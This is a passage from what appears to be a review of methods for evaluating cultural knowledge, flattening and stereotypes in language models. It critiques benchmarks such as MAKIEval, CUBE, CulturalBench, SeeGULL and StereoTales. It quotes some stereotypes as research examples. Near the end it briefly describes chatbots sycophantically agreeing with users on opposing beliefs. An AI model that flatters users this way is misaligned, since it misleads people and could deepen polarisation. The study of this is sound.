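Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, tested seven models in 13 languages on 19 countries and regions. Their method, MAKIEval, scores ordinary prose in four steps:

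1. The model writes about 50 words on an everyday scene, such as a person from China having dinner. The scenes involve food, drinks, clothing, books, music or transport. Some prompts name the country, some give only a typical first name, such as Juan for Spain, and neutral prompts give neither. Each model answers each prompt 500 times.
2. GPT-4o-mini lists the relevant entities in each text and labels their level of detail. For food, an entity can be a dish (Kung Pao chicken), a type of dish (stir-fry), an ingredient (onion) or a class of ingredients (vegetables).
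3. A program searches Wikidata for each entity's name in the language of the prompt, including alternative names, and then in English. Wikidata's identifiers are the same in every language, so the Chinese and English names for Kung Pao chicken count as one dish.
4. If a name has several meanings, the program picks one. "Lemon" could be a fruit or a film, so the program follows each candidate's "instance of", "subclass of" and "part of" links upwards. It keeps a candidate if any path reaches a relevant category, such as food. It then looks up the country of origin, or the nationality of the author or performer.

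In samples from four languages, between 86% and 91% of the entities GPT-4o-mini extracted were correct, and it missed no more than 3% of those it should have found. A common error was listing utensils as food, which the Wikidata search can correct.

The linking step is weaker. Depending on the topic, 26% to 36% of the entities had no match in Wikidata. Zhao and colleagues found many books, songs and dishes that don't exist among the unmatched names. MAKIEval correctly excludes these, but the researchers don't report what share of the unmatched names were invented. Clothing, which Wikidata documents poorly, had the most unmatched names, so some of those were probably real garments.

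The researchers also tried Hausa and Yoruba but dropped both because the open models' texts were often incoherent or unrelated to the prompt. The results therefore exclude the languages in which these models did worst.

### Four scores

MAKIEval computes four scores from the matched entities:

granularity = entities that name a particular thing ÷ all matched entities

diversity = number of different matched entities

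specificity = entities linked to the country in the prompt ÷ all matched entities

consensus(A, B) = |Q_A ∩ Q_B| ÷ |Q_A ∪ Q_B|

For granularity, "spaghetti" and "coriander" count as specific items, while "pasta dishes" and "herbs" do not. In the last formula, Q_A and Q_B are the sets of entities a model mentions in languages A and B in response to the same prompt. Suppose a model's English texts about dinner in China mention Kung Pao chicken, mapo tofu and dumplings, and its Chinese texts mention Kung Pao chicken, mapo tofu and hotpot. The two sets contain four dishes in total and share two of them, so the consensus is 0.5.

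Zhao and colleagues treat higher scores as better because they expect people's descriptions of their own region to be detailed and varied, to mention local items, and to be consistent across languages. They did not collect texts from people to check this. A text about someone in Delhi ordering a pizza lowers the specificity score for India, although many people in Delhi eat pizza. Mentioning coriander raises the granularity score but gives little information about a culture, since cooks use it in much of the world.

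Consensus also depends on how many entities the model mentions in each language. If a model mentions 40 dishes in English and 20 of the same dishes in Hindi, the score is 0.5, even though the Hindi texts don't contradict the English ones. A model that mentions the same three dishes in every language scores 1.

### What MAKIEval found

Of the seven models tested, all now outdated, Llama 3 had the highest average diversity, with 36.65 different entities for each combination of language, topic and country, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest, with 14.62. An appendix gives somewhat different averages, with Llama 3 still first at 39.3, but Qwen last at 13.3, below DeepSeek at 16.5. The team ran Llama 3 on its own computers and used DeepSeek through a public interface, so different randomness settings may explain part of the gap. The top-ranked Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, and a version with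 70 billion averaged only 27.6, which fits the finding by Wright and colleagues that larger models make less varied claims.

The lowest diversity came from English prompts about books and the United States. In one set of 500 texts, 499 mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The novel is American, so specificity would be close to 100%, but diversity was close to 1. If the one remaining text named one other book, sample coverage would be 99.8%, but cultural coverage of American literature would be close to zero.

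Models mentioned slightly more distinct entities when the prompt was in the country's own language, 26.5 on average compared with 23.6 in other languages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that texts in a country's own language describe its culture in more varied ways, but they also found many exceptions. Wikidata could account for some of the difference, because an Indian dish is more likely to have a name there in Hindi than in Thai, so the program may recognise more Indian dishes in Hindi texts.

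The language influenced the answers even when the prompt didn't name a country. Llama 3's neutral texts in Turkish and Chinese often mentioned Turkish and Chinese things. Naming the country raised specificity in most cases, and using a typical first name had a weaker effect.

The rise in specificity was largest for English prompts, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that models show stronger cultural awareness in English. But a larger rise can simply reflect a lower starting point. Suppose that naming Turkey raises specificity from 60% to 80% in Turkish and from 5% to 65% in English. The gain is three times as large in English, but the Turkish texts still contain more Turkish items. This objection matters most when the prompt's language already suggests the country. It applies less to, for example, a Turkish prompt about Japan, and English also had larger gains in most such cases.

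Granularity depended more on the language than on the country. For most models, texts in Chinese were more detailed than those in English or Turkish, whichever country they were about. Average consensus ranged from 0.11 for Mistral to 0.21 for the larger Llama 3. In GPT-4o-mini's texts about food, consensus was higher between European languages, and between Japanese and Korean, than between most other language pairs.

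### What to divide by

MAKIEval measures diversity as the number of distinct entities and specificity as a share of outputs. Cultural coverage is the share of a reference list that appears in the outputs. For example, if a model writes 100 texts about dinner in a certain country and an evaluator has a list of the country's 40 best-known dishes, coverage is the share of those 40 dishes that the texts mention. The three measures can rank the same models differently.

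| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention a listed dish | 90 | 30 |
| Different listed dishes | 3 | 15 |
| Share of the reference list | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| Share of outputs | 90% | 30% |

The share of outputs shows what one user can expect. Someone who asks once has a 90% chance of getting a local dish from model A, but only a 30% chance from model B. The count shows how much variety users see as a group, and model B does better on this measure. The share of the list shows how much of the cuisine never appears, which for model B is 25 of the 40 dishes.

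Counting the listed items a model mentions is enough to compare two models on the same country, provided both write the same number of texts of similar length. The count is less useful for comparing countries, because 15 dishes might be most of one country's list and a small fraction of another's. Dividing by the length of the list corrects for this but can make a poorly documented country appear better covered. If volunteers have documented 400 dishes for one country and 40 for another, a model that mentions 15 from each covers 3.75% of the first list and 37.5% of the second.

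MAKIEval avoids this problem because it uses Wikidata only to recognise entities, not to define what a model should mention. But its diversity score counts every matched entity on the topic, so Italian dishes raise the score of texts about India. To measure the variety of Indian food in those texts, an evaluator would have to count only the entities linked to India.

### Haitian Creole

MAKIEval's scores depend heavily on the knowledge base used. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (Clervilsson and Guo, September 2026) adapted them to Haitian Creole, which has more than 13 million speakers, but found only one usable Haitian food and five music genres in Wikidata. A model could therefore reach full coverage of Haitian food by mentioning a single dish.

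They therefore used Wikidata only for authors and locations, and added missing entries by hand. Native speakers compiled the lists for food, music groups, types of music, festivals, and political figures and heroes. Four native speakers annotated the entries. Two lived in Haiti, one in Europe and one in the United States. Three of the four were born in the capital, Port-au-Prince, so the lists may contain less from the countryside.

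Instead of writing a scene, the models filled in a blank, ten times per prompt. Some prompts mentioned Haiti, such as one about what every Haitian household cooks on 1 January. Others gave no cultural cue beyond the language, such as "My favorite holiday of the whole year is" followed by a blank. The researchers considered several model families, but most wrote only a few coherent sentences in Haitian Creole, so they tested a medium and a large model from Mistral. They used four scores:

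- **Specificity** is the share of answers to prompts about Haiti that match the list.
- **Bias** is the share of answers to prompts without a cultural cue that do not match the list.
- **Diversity** is the number of different list entries a model gives, divided by the number of all its valid answers.
- **Variation** is the number of different answers to a prompt, divided by ten.

The medium model had higher specificity in most categories, and the large model generally had higher diversity. Clervilsson and Guo conclude that the large model draws on a broader range of Haitian entities when it gives a suitable answer. Their formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it divides by the number of valid answers, not by the length of the list. In the earlier example, model A would have a diversity of 3/90, or 0.03, and model B 15/30, or 0.5. A third model that gave one listed dish in 100 attempts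 would score 1, the maximum. The large Mistral model gave fewer valid answers, so it could have scored higher without naming more Haitian entities.

The researchers also compared Haitian Creole with French for food, music groups and locations. The medium model generally did better in French, with the largest gap for locations. But ChatGPT produced the French lists for food and music groups, while people compiled the Haitian ones. This probably helped the French scores, because a model-written list tends to contain what models often mention.

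For music groups, the model showed no measurable bias in Haitian Creole, but in French it sometimes named international acts such as the Korean group BTS. The bias score counts this as an error, although many people in France listen to BTS. Clervilsson and Guo suggest that the model associates Haiti mainly with local musicians and gives French speakers wider access to global culture. If so, a bias score of zero can also reflect a narrow picture of Haiti.

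### Missed and wrong links

Haitian Creole spelling varies, and the program accepted only exact matches with the lists. If a list contained the pork dish *griyo*, the program missed the spellings *griot* and *grio* unless someone had added them. It also missed French forms of place names, such as "Port-au-Prince" for *Potoprens*, which lowered specificity scores and raised bias scores for answers that named a real Haitian place. The researchers corrected such cases by hand where they could.

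Looser matching can wrongly count different items as the same. *Diri kole* is a particular Haitian dish of rice and beans. *Diri ak pwa* literally means "rice and beans" but refers to something else, so a program that matched by meaning could confuse the two.

Linking errors affect each measure differently:

| Error | Distinct entities | Share of the list | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program misses a mention of a listed dish | Falls only if it misses every mention of that dish | Falls only if it misses every mention of that dish | Changes with each missed mention |
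| It counts two spellings as two dishes | Rises | Can rise or fall if the list also contains both spellings | Stays the same |
| It links a name to the wrong dish | Can rise or fall | Includes a dish the model never mentioned | Changes if the wrong dish comes from another country |

The measured share of local items in a model's outputs also depends on how the program counts unmatched names. Suppose a model mentions 50 Haitian dishes and 50 foreign ones, and the program fails to recognise 20 of the Haitian dishes. If the unmatched names stay in the denominator, as in the Haitian evaluation, the share is 30/100, or 30%. If the program drops them, as MAKIEval does, the share is 30/80, or 37.5%. Both figures are below the true value of 50%. Dropping unmatched names gives the right share only if the program misses local and foreign dishes at the same rate, which is unlikely for a poorly documented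 culture.

Consensus is especially sensitive to missing links, because a link missing in one language makes the same answer look different across two languages. The two sets of dishes from China, for example, have a score of 0.5. If Wikidata lacks the Chinese name for mapo tofu, the sets share one of four dishes and the score falls to 0.25. If the program links the Chinese name to a fifth dish, the score falls to 0.2. The low consensus that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect gaps in Wikidata. These gaps could also explain why European languages agreed more with one another, since Wikidata may have more complete names in those languages.

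### Matching images to a list

*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad et al., 2024) introduced CUBE, a benchmark for image generators that covers the food, landmarks and art of eight countries. To build the list of items, a program started from general Wikidata items such as "dish" and followed links to more specific ones, up to four steps away. It kept the items that had a country listed in Wikidata. "Bread" has no country, so the program followed another link and found filone, a bread from Italy. This produced about 500,000 items. GPT-4 Turbo then removed those that didn't belong, and GPT-4 added popular ones that were missing. The final list has about 300,000.

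To measure diversity, the researchers asked for eight images of something general, such as tourist landmarks, without naming a country. A program matched each image to the most similar item on the list. The researchers then computed the Vendi score, divided it by the number of images and multiplied the result by a quality rating between 0 and 1:

cultural diversity = average quality × (Vendi score ÷ number of images)

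If the eight images show eight different dishes, the part in brackets is 1. If they show two dishes four times each, it is 0.25. The researchers also computed versions that treat two images as identical if they come from the same country or the same continent. For food, the best of the four models was Google's Imagen 2, with 0.91 for dishes, 0.59 for countries and 0.32 for continents. These scores are equivalent to about seven equally common dishes, five countries and between two and three continents in a set of eight images.

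Multiplying by quality lowered the score for dishes from 0.91 to 0.24. Imagen 2's average quality for food was only 0.27, so even eight completely different dishes could not have scored higher than that. Kannen and colleagues treat such low final scores as evidence that image models fall far short of the world's cultural diversity, but the separate figures for countries and continents are better evidence of a narrow range.

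CUBE divides by the number of images rather than the length of its list, because the list averages about 12,500 items for each country and category and a set has only eight images. The matching step has no "none of these" option, so it matches an invented dish to the closest real one, whereas MAKIEval would drop an invented name. When the researchers asked Imagen 2 for particular dishes, Brazilian raters gave the images an average of 1.9 out of 5 for how well they matched the request, and American raters gave 3.4. Many of the matches may therefore have been to dishes that local people would not recognise in the picture.

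### English and local-language Wikipedia

A knowledge base can also consist of claims instead of named things. Wright and colleagues compared models' claims with Wikipedia articles to find out whose account of events the models follow. They used their topics on eight countries whose main language has one of the 20 most active Wikipedias. They used GPT-5 to split the English and local-language articles on each topic into claims. They then used a multilingual embedding model to find likely matches among the models' claims, and GPT-5 to check which pairs matched. They left out answers written with retrieval, because these might have copied Wikipedia directly.

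For each version of Wikipedia, the researchers kept only the claims that matched between the articles and the models' outputs, and computed their Hill-Shannon diversity. In five of the eight countries, the models' claims matched a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local-language ones. The local-language result was not significantly higher in any country. Topics about the United States scored higher than those about any other country.

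Wright and colleagues conclude that someone asking in English is more likely to get the English account of a topic than the local one. All the answers were in English, so the comparison does not show what someone asking in Hindi or Korean would get.

The comparison also doesn't account for how many claims each article contains. Suppose an English article contains 200 claims and the local-language article contains 50, and a model states 40% of each. If all the matching claims are equally common, the diversity is 80 for English and 20 for the local language, although the model covers both articles equally well. The researchers chose only topics with a reasonably developed English article, which may have favoured English. Dividing the number of matched claims by the number in each article would show how much of the gap comes from article length. Matching across languages is also harder than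 matching English with English, so the program may have missed more of the claims from the local-language article.

### Quizzes about culture

Quizzes about specific customs avoid the linking problem. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,227 questions about 45 countries and regions. People wrote questions from their own experience, with help from an AI system, and revised them until they were hard for a chatbot. One question is what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats, and the answer is a packet of tissues. Five people from the country or region then checked each question and could select several answers. The researchers kept about half of the 2,486 questions, those for which at least four of the five people agreed on an answer.

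This rule produces a reliable answer key, but it removes customs known in only one part of a country. SCALE keeps such customs because it required only one local judge's approval.

The question format changed the scores considerably. When GPT-4o chose from four options, it did almost as well as people. When it had to judge whether each option was true or false, its score fell by 27.3 percentage points to 61.5%, while people scored 92.6%. Multiple-choice options can contain clues to the answer. A program that never saw the question scored 40% by picking the option whose embedding was closest to that of the culture's name, compared with 25% for random guessing. These scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

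Models' accuracy was also 19.8 points lower on questions with several correct answers than on questions with one. For example, a model asked which utensils Chinese people usually use might accept chopsticks and reject spoons. This error is closer to what diversity metrics measure, because the model accepts the best-known answer and leaves out another correct one.

However, a quiz does not measure what a model mentions without being asked about it. A model could answer the question about tissue packets correctly but never include one in a story set in a Singapore food court. Conversely, MAKIEval would count a mention of *diri kole* even if the model described the dish as a soup, an error that a quiz question about its ingredients could reveal.

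Chiu and colleagues deliberately collected questions that a chatbot got wrong, so a score of 60% on their quiz doesn't mean that a model knows 60% of everyday customs. Scores are also hard to compare between regions, because the people who wrote questions for one region may have been better at finding difficult ones.

### A framework for combining the tests

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* lists the abilities that a full evaluation should cover. The table gives an example of each ability and shows how much of that ability can be measured by counting entities.

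| Ability | Example | What entity counts measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing whether culture matters | The chemical symbol for gold is the same everywhere | Nothing |
| Working out which culture is relevant | Whether it is polite to leave food on a plate depends on the country | Whether a language or a first name changes the answer |
| Knowing enough, and accurately | Naming lesser-known places to visit in Brazil | Which places appear, but not whether the description is right |
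| Showing variety within a culture | Describing both parathas in northern India and idli in the south | The number of dishes, but not whether they come from different regions |
| Responding appropriately | Using honorifics in a formal Japanese email | Nothing |

The framework separates tests of knowledge, such as whether idli is a South Indian dish, from tests of perception, such as whether an email sounds respectful. A program can check the first kind against a source, but the second depends on people's judgment. If the raters all come from a country's dominant group, a model can score well even though its answers sound wrong to people from other groups.

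The paper reports no scores for any model, so nobody yet knows whether the five abilities rise and fall together. It also warns against combining them into a single score without a specific purpose. A company launching a product in one country might give little weight to global variety, but it would matter for a general chatbot. The paper suggests putting different tests on a common scale by estimating how many errors a user would encounter in a given number of queries. This would be easier to interpret than an average of percentages with different denominators, but evaluators would still have to decide whether an omission counts as an error.

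## Stereotypes in what models say about cultures

A model can get a perfect specificity score by repeating a cliché. Suppose it writes 100 short texts about a person from Japan eating dinner, and the dinner is always sushi. Specificity is 100% because all the food is Japanese. No single text is wrong, since people in Japan do eat sushi, but together the texts misrepresent what people there eat by leaving out other common dinners, such as curry and noodles. MAKIEval's diversity score would reveal this repetition, as it did for the 499 texts that mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. It would not reveal the stereotype if the model picked from twenty dishes that all come from tourist menus.

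### True, overused and demeaning generalisations

Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023), in *SeeGULL*, define stereotypes as generalised beliefs about categories of people. They point out that not every association is a stereotype. Texts may link women with both breast cancer and nursing, but only the link with nursing is a common stereotype. At least three kinds of generalisation can appear in a model's output, and each needs a different check:

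| Kind | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| True generalisation | Rice is a staple food in Japan | Whether it holds for most of the group |
| Cliché | A South Indian household wakes to the smell of filter coffee | Whether it appears much more often than in real life |
| False or demeaning stereotype | Nigerians are scammers | Whether it is false, and whether it degrades people |

The coffee example comes from *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), for which people from across India marked faults in model-written stories. One participant said that South Indians do drink coffee, but not always filter coffee, and that many prefer tea. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the model's sentence, and a single story with filter coffee is harmless, so an evaluator has to read many stories to see the problem.

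*TALES* separates clichés from oversimplification, in which a general term replaces a local one. For example, a story set in Kolkata called the decorative floor art at a wedding "rangoli", although the local word is "alpana". A count of Indian entities would include either word.

Researchers also use the term "flattening" for a narrow picture of a group. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) treats stereotyping as a subtype of flattening in which the narrow picture is stereotypical. If every Kenyan character in a model's stories were a dentist, the stories would flatten Kenyans without repeating a known stereotype.

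### Words that mark one group off from another

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, developed a way to find stereotypes without a list of them. It builds on the observation that people often mention someone's race or gender only when it differs from an assumed default. The method has three steps:

1. A model writes self-descriptions in response to prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 of these, covering 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender.
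2. For each word, a program compares the odds of finding it in one group's descriptions with the odds for a default group. The defaults were White people and men.
3. The program takes the logarithm of the ratio, adjusts it for how common the word is overall, and keeps words whose difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. A word that marks Asian women has to pass this test against both White people and men.

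GPT-4 described one Asian woman as having "almond-shaped eyes" and a "petite frame" that let her avoid drawing attention. It described one White man as having pale skin that sometimes reddened in the sun.

Cheng and colleagues also counted words from existing lists of stereotypes about Black and White Americans. The models' descriptions contained more of these words than descriptions people wrote from the same prompt. But the models used only the positive or neutral words, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "violent" or "lazy". GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of Black stereotypes when it described White people than when it described Black people. The lists missed phrases about the strength and resilience of Black women, which seem flattering but reduce them to a stereotype.

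The method finds differences, but a person has to decide which are stereotypes. It cannot find stereotypes about the default groups, because their descriptions serve as the baseline.

### Who supplies the list of stereotypes

To build SeeGULL, Jha and colleagues had three language models generate 80,977 pairs of a group and a trait, such as "Italian, gangsters". They sent the 1,000 most distinctive pairs for each of eight world regions to three annotators living in that region. The annotators said whether each pair reflected a common belief in society, regardless of whether they agreed with it.

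SeeGULL contains 7,750 pairs that at least one of three annotators recognised as a stereotype. This is a lenient threshold, since nearly all of the roughly 8,000 pairs annotated met it. All three annotators agreed on 1,171. The annotators were also less local than the method suggests, because 89 people from 16 countries judged beliefs about 178 countries.

A second set of annotators identified with the same regions but lived in North America. The three who identified with South Asia all recognised the stereotype that Indians smell bad, but none of the three annotators living in South Asia did. Two annotators in Japan's region recognised the stereotype that Japanese people are greedy, but none in North America did. A list compiled in one place will therefore miss stereotypes that circulate elsewhere. *AfriStereo* (2025) similarly argues that a model may do well on existing benchmarks because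 they contain few of the stereotypes that matter in Africa.

To build *StereoKG*, Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) searched Reddit and Twitter for questions such as "Why are Germans…" and statements such as "Americans are so…". A program turned these into 4,722 entries about five nationalities and five religious groups. Three students rated a sample of 100 entries and judged 59.2% of those based on several similar posts to be coherent, complete and relevant, compared with 44% of those based on a single post. On average, the students had heard of only 21% of the sampled beliefs before, so many entries may record one person's opinion instead of a widespread stereotype.

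### Variety among real members of a group

A list can only reveal stereotypes that someone has written down. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) instead compared models' answers with real people's in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 participants for 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. In mid-2023, they had four models answer the same open questions from the perspective of each identity, with 100 answers per group and question. Topics included immigration and what life is like for members of the group.

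Some participants answered as themselves, and others imagined belonging to a different group, so Wang and colleagues could test whether a model's answers were closer to what members say or to what outsiders imagine. On the question about daily life, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six similarity measures for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision who could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

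Wang and colleagues measured variety by the share of unusual words, the average distance between embeddings, the total spread of the embeddings, and the number of positions taken on a five-point scale. By nearly every measure, models writing as members of a group gave less varied answers than the group's real members. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five positions across 100 answers. When they wrote as non-binary people, the models often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants described using different pronouns and disagreeing about who counts as non-binary.

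Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 increased the number of unusual words to the human level, but only because the text had become partly nonsensical. The other measures stayed below the human level. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" often brought answers closer to those of group members, but a difference remained.

The models are old, but Wang and colleagues argue that flattening will persist as long as training rewards the most likely text. Newer work on surveys also finds flattening. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models answer as a typical person from a country, their answers are far more concentrated than those of real respondents. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes a loss of variation between countries to post-training and to fine-tuning on survey data.

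### The same story with different names

Models can flatten differences within countries and between them at the same time. Eriksson and colleagues, for example, found that models understate the differences between societies' norms. In fiction, different names and food can hide how similarly a model portrays different societies.

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The stories contained national symbols but mostly shared one plot, in which someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by returning to tradition and organising a community event.

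Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, using children's stories that five models wrote on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. A classifier trained on GPT-4o mini's stories identified the nationality almost perfectly (0.968 out of 1). After the researchers masked the 11% of words most strongly tied to each country, the classifier did no better than chance. For the other models, the share of words masked to reach chance was between 9% and 17%. Many of the masked words were names and sports. The stories often included a school named after something local, such as a South Korean school called Hanbok, after the traditional dress, which would count as a Korean item in a specificity score.

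The stories also became more alike after masking. For GPT-4o mini, the overlap in four-word sequences between countries rose by 28%, but only from 1.6% to 2.1%. This is better evidence of shared phrases than of a fixed template. Two stories can have the same plot without sharing any four-word sequence, so the overlap is a poor measure of how similar their plots are.

Bhatt and colleagues then looked up the masked words in SeeGULL. They conclude that many are stereotypical, but in GPT-4o mini's stories the highest share of matching words for any country was 1.9%, for Australia. SeeGULL mostly lists traits of people, such as "dishonest", so the lookup can't identify an overused food or garment. Bhatt and colleagues also report that the matching words were offensive on average for 19 countries. The ten highest averages are all whole numbers or exact thirds, as they would be if each came from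 one word rated by three people, so some of these results may depend on a single word.

### Harmful associations in recent models

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for *StereoTales*, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as their religion, and left the rest open. The models wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages, and three other models extracted the character's remaining attributes. The researchers then computed:

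lift(a, b) = share of characters with attribute a who also have b ÷ share of all characters who have b

If 4% of all characters work in finance but 12% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant pairs of attributes with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in the UK judged whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. An evaluator who read one story at a time would miss these patterns, because a single story about a Jewish banker can be unobjectionable. Models like these score close to 100% on older multiple-choice tests of bias.

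Harmful associations also varied with the prompt language. About half of those a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. English prompts led models to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A test in English alone would miss many such associations. The ratings may also have missed local stereotypes, because people in the UK judged associations that arose in Hindi or Arabic stories.

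### Naming the country

Naming a country in the prompt usually makes answers more local, but it can also make them more stereotyped. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) compared prompts in a local language with the same prompts preceded by a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

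They also tried steering, which changes the model's internal activations instead of the prompt. They averaged the activations for prompts that named the country, subtracted the average for prompts that didn't, and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. The similarity scores compare 30 versions of each of 24 stories, and higher scores mean less variety.

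| | Local language only | Country named | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the local city | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Chose the local first name | 61% | 91% | 74% |
| Similarity of Turkish stories | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 |
| Similarity of Russian stories | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 |

Stories set in the same country share place names and other details, so some increase in similarity is expected. For GPT-4o, average similarity rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, barely more than the margin of error. A language model judged the stories more stereotyped when the prompt named the country, and less so with steering. Nobody from the cultures checked these judgments, so the evidence for more stereotyping is weaker than the evidence for better local knowledge.

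### Stereotypes in the reference list

If a cultural knowledge base contains stereotypes, a model can raise its measured cultural coverage by repeating them. Deshpande and colleagues treat cultural knowledge and stereotypes as interchangeable in their knowledge graph, StereoKG, because they consider the boundary between the two unclear. The words most strongly tied to the French in the graph include "croissants" and "elitist". If an evaluator used it as a reference list, a text that called the French elitist would score as well as one that mentioned croissants. With SeeGULL, matching a stereotype in this way would count against the model.

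The risk of stereotyping is greater for assertions than for entities. Listing a real garment such as the kimono does not stereotype anyone, but putting one on every character does, and a program that only searches for the word cannot detect this. In one *TALES* story set in Rajasthan, pupils wore festival clothes to an ordinary day at school. All the garments were local, so they would have raised the specificity score.

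The methods for building knowledge bases can also favour clichés, since both CANDLE and MANGO look for what sets a culture apart from others. But when Tonga and colleagues had two native speakers per country check 30 assertions about weddings and death from their own graph, the speakers judged the majority free of stereotypes for most of the countries and languages. This was partly because the model had used cautious words such as "might". The sample is small, and Tonga and colleagues recommend a larger audit.

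It is unclear how much stereotypes inflate models' coverage scores. Researchers could test this directly by scoring models against a knowledge base, removing the entries that local people consider stereotyped, and scoring the models again, but none of the knowledge-base projects described here has done this.

### Weighting by how common a practice is

One remedy is to compare how often something appears in a model's texts with how often it occurs in life:

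overuse = share of texts that mention the item ÷ share of real cases that include it

If sushi appears in all 100 dinner texts but in 5% of actual dinners, its overuse ratio is 20. If rice appears in 80% of texts and 70% of dinners, its ratio is 1.1. The ratio separates a cliché from a true generalisation, which a list of Japanese dishes can't do. But writers often choose striking details, so texts written by local people from the same prompt may be a fairer comparison than real dinners.

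In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states and compared the characters with census figures. In birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, the share of families from the "General" castes, which are outside the government's categories for disadvantaged groups, was 54 percentage points higher than in the population. Asking for "a different story" reduced the gap to 43 points. In some other states, the same request overcorrected, leaving these castes under-represented.

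National figures can also be too coarse. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. A single national weight would make a custom that is normal in one region look rare. For most countries, nobody has collected regional figures.

### Ratings by members of the culture

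People who know a place can notice faults that entity counts miss. For the main *TALES* study, 108 annotators from 71 places in India read 540 stories set in their own regions, and 88% of the stories contained at least one fault. This figure includes spelling and logical errors, so it isn't a rate of stereotyping. The annotators also rated how relatable each story was, from 1 to 5:

| Model | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability |
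|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Aya 32B | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |

Llama's stories had by far the fewest cultural items but were as relatable as Gemma's and slightly more so than GPT-4.1's, so adding local items doesn't reliably make a story feel more authentic. Most of the faults did not seem to come from missing knowledge. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the faults into quiz questions, the models answered an average of 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages.

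Each annotator read a personalised set of stories, so the study can't show whether two people from the same town would mark the same clichés. Clear instructions may help raters agree. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tells raters to count a cultural characteristic as stereotyping only if the text uses it in a generalised, clichéd, exaggerated or reductive way.

Language models are cheaper than human raters, but they make systematic errors. In *StereoTales*, their harm ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with people's. The models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about religion, immigration and income, and overestimated the harm of stereotypes about gender.

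### Measuring and increasing variety

An evaluator can also measure variety directly, as Wang and colleagues did. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* combines a flattening score with a manual check of whether the narrow content is also stereotypical. Both steps are necessary because more variety can come from new stereotypes. When Seth and colleagues asked for different stories about death rituals in Odisha, more of the stories featured tribal communities, but they used the generic word "tribal" without naming any tribe.

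The way developers ask for variety also affects the output. Le Jeune and colleagues found that encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference compared with a neutral prompt, while forbidding stereotypical portrayals tended to reduce harmful associations. Wang and colleagues suggest increasing the range of answers by describing individuals instead of demographic groups. Random personas with details such as a pet and a favourite meal produced the widest range for three of their four models, and all four reached their maximum without labels for race, gender, age or disability.

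## One-sided answers and political polarisation

Stereotyped answers give readers a wrong picture of other people. One-sided political answers could also change readers' own opinions and add to polarisation, in which people move further apart in their opinions or, for affective polarisation, in their feelings about opponents.

Answers can change opinions without polarising them. Suppose liberals average 3 and conservatives average 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the gap is 4. If a chatbot agrees with everyone and each group moves half a point further from the centre, the gap grows to 5. If it moves everyone half a point to the left, the gap is still 4. If it moves both groups half a point towards the centre, the gap shrinks to 3.

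### How answers could push people apart

Chatbots tend to agree with their users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a harmless example, noting that a chatbot is likely to affirm both a user who thinks movies are getting longer and one who thinks they are getting shorter. If chatbots do the same with politics, they could strengthen opposite beliefs in different people.

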